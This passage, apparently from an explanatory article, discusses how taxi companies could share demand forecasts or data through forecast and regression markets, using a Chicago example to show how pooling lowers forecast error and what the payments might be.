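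Submitting forecasts rather than ride records would protect passengers' privacy but lose some of the benefit of pooling. Predico requires forecasts for the whole period, so a company that drives only at night would have to guess the daytime demand. The owner of a concert calendar might have no forecast to submit. A regression market could use both companies' data, because it combines the data before making the forecast.

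Setting the price is harder for taxis than for wind power. A taxi company would have to estimate what its errors cost in empty driving and missed passengers, and cosine similarity wouldn't help because it ignores the level of demand. The payments might also be small. In Chicago, pooling cut the median company's citywide error from 20% to 18%. If that company paid €1,000 per percentage point, the other 15 contributors would share €2,000, an average of about €133 each. Payments could be much larger for a district that is hard to forecast from one company's log.
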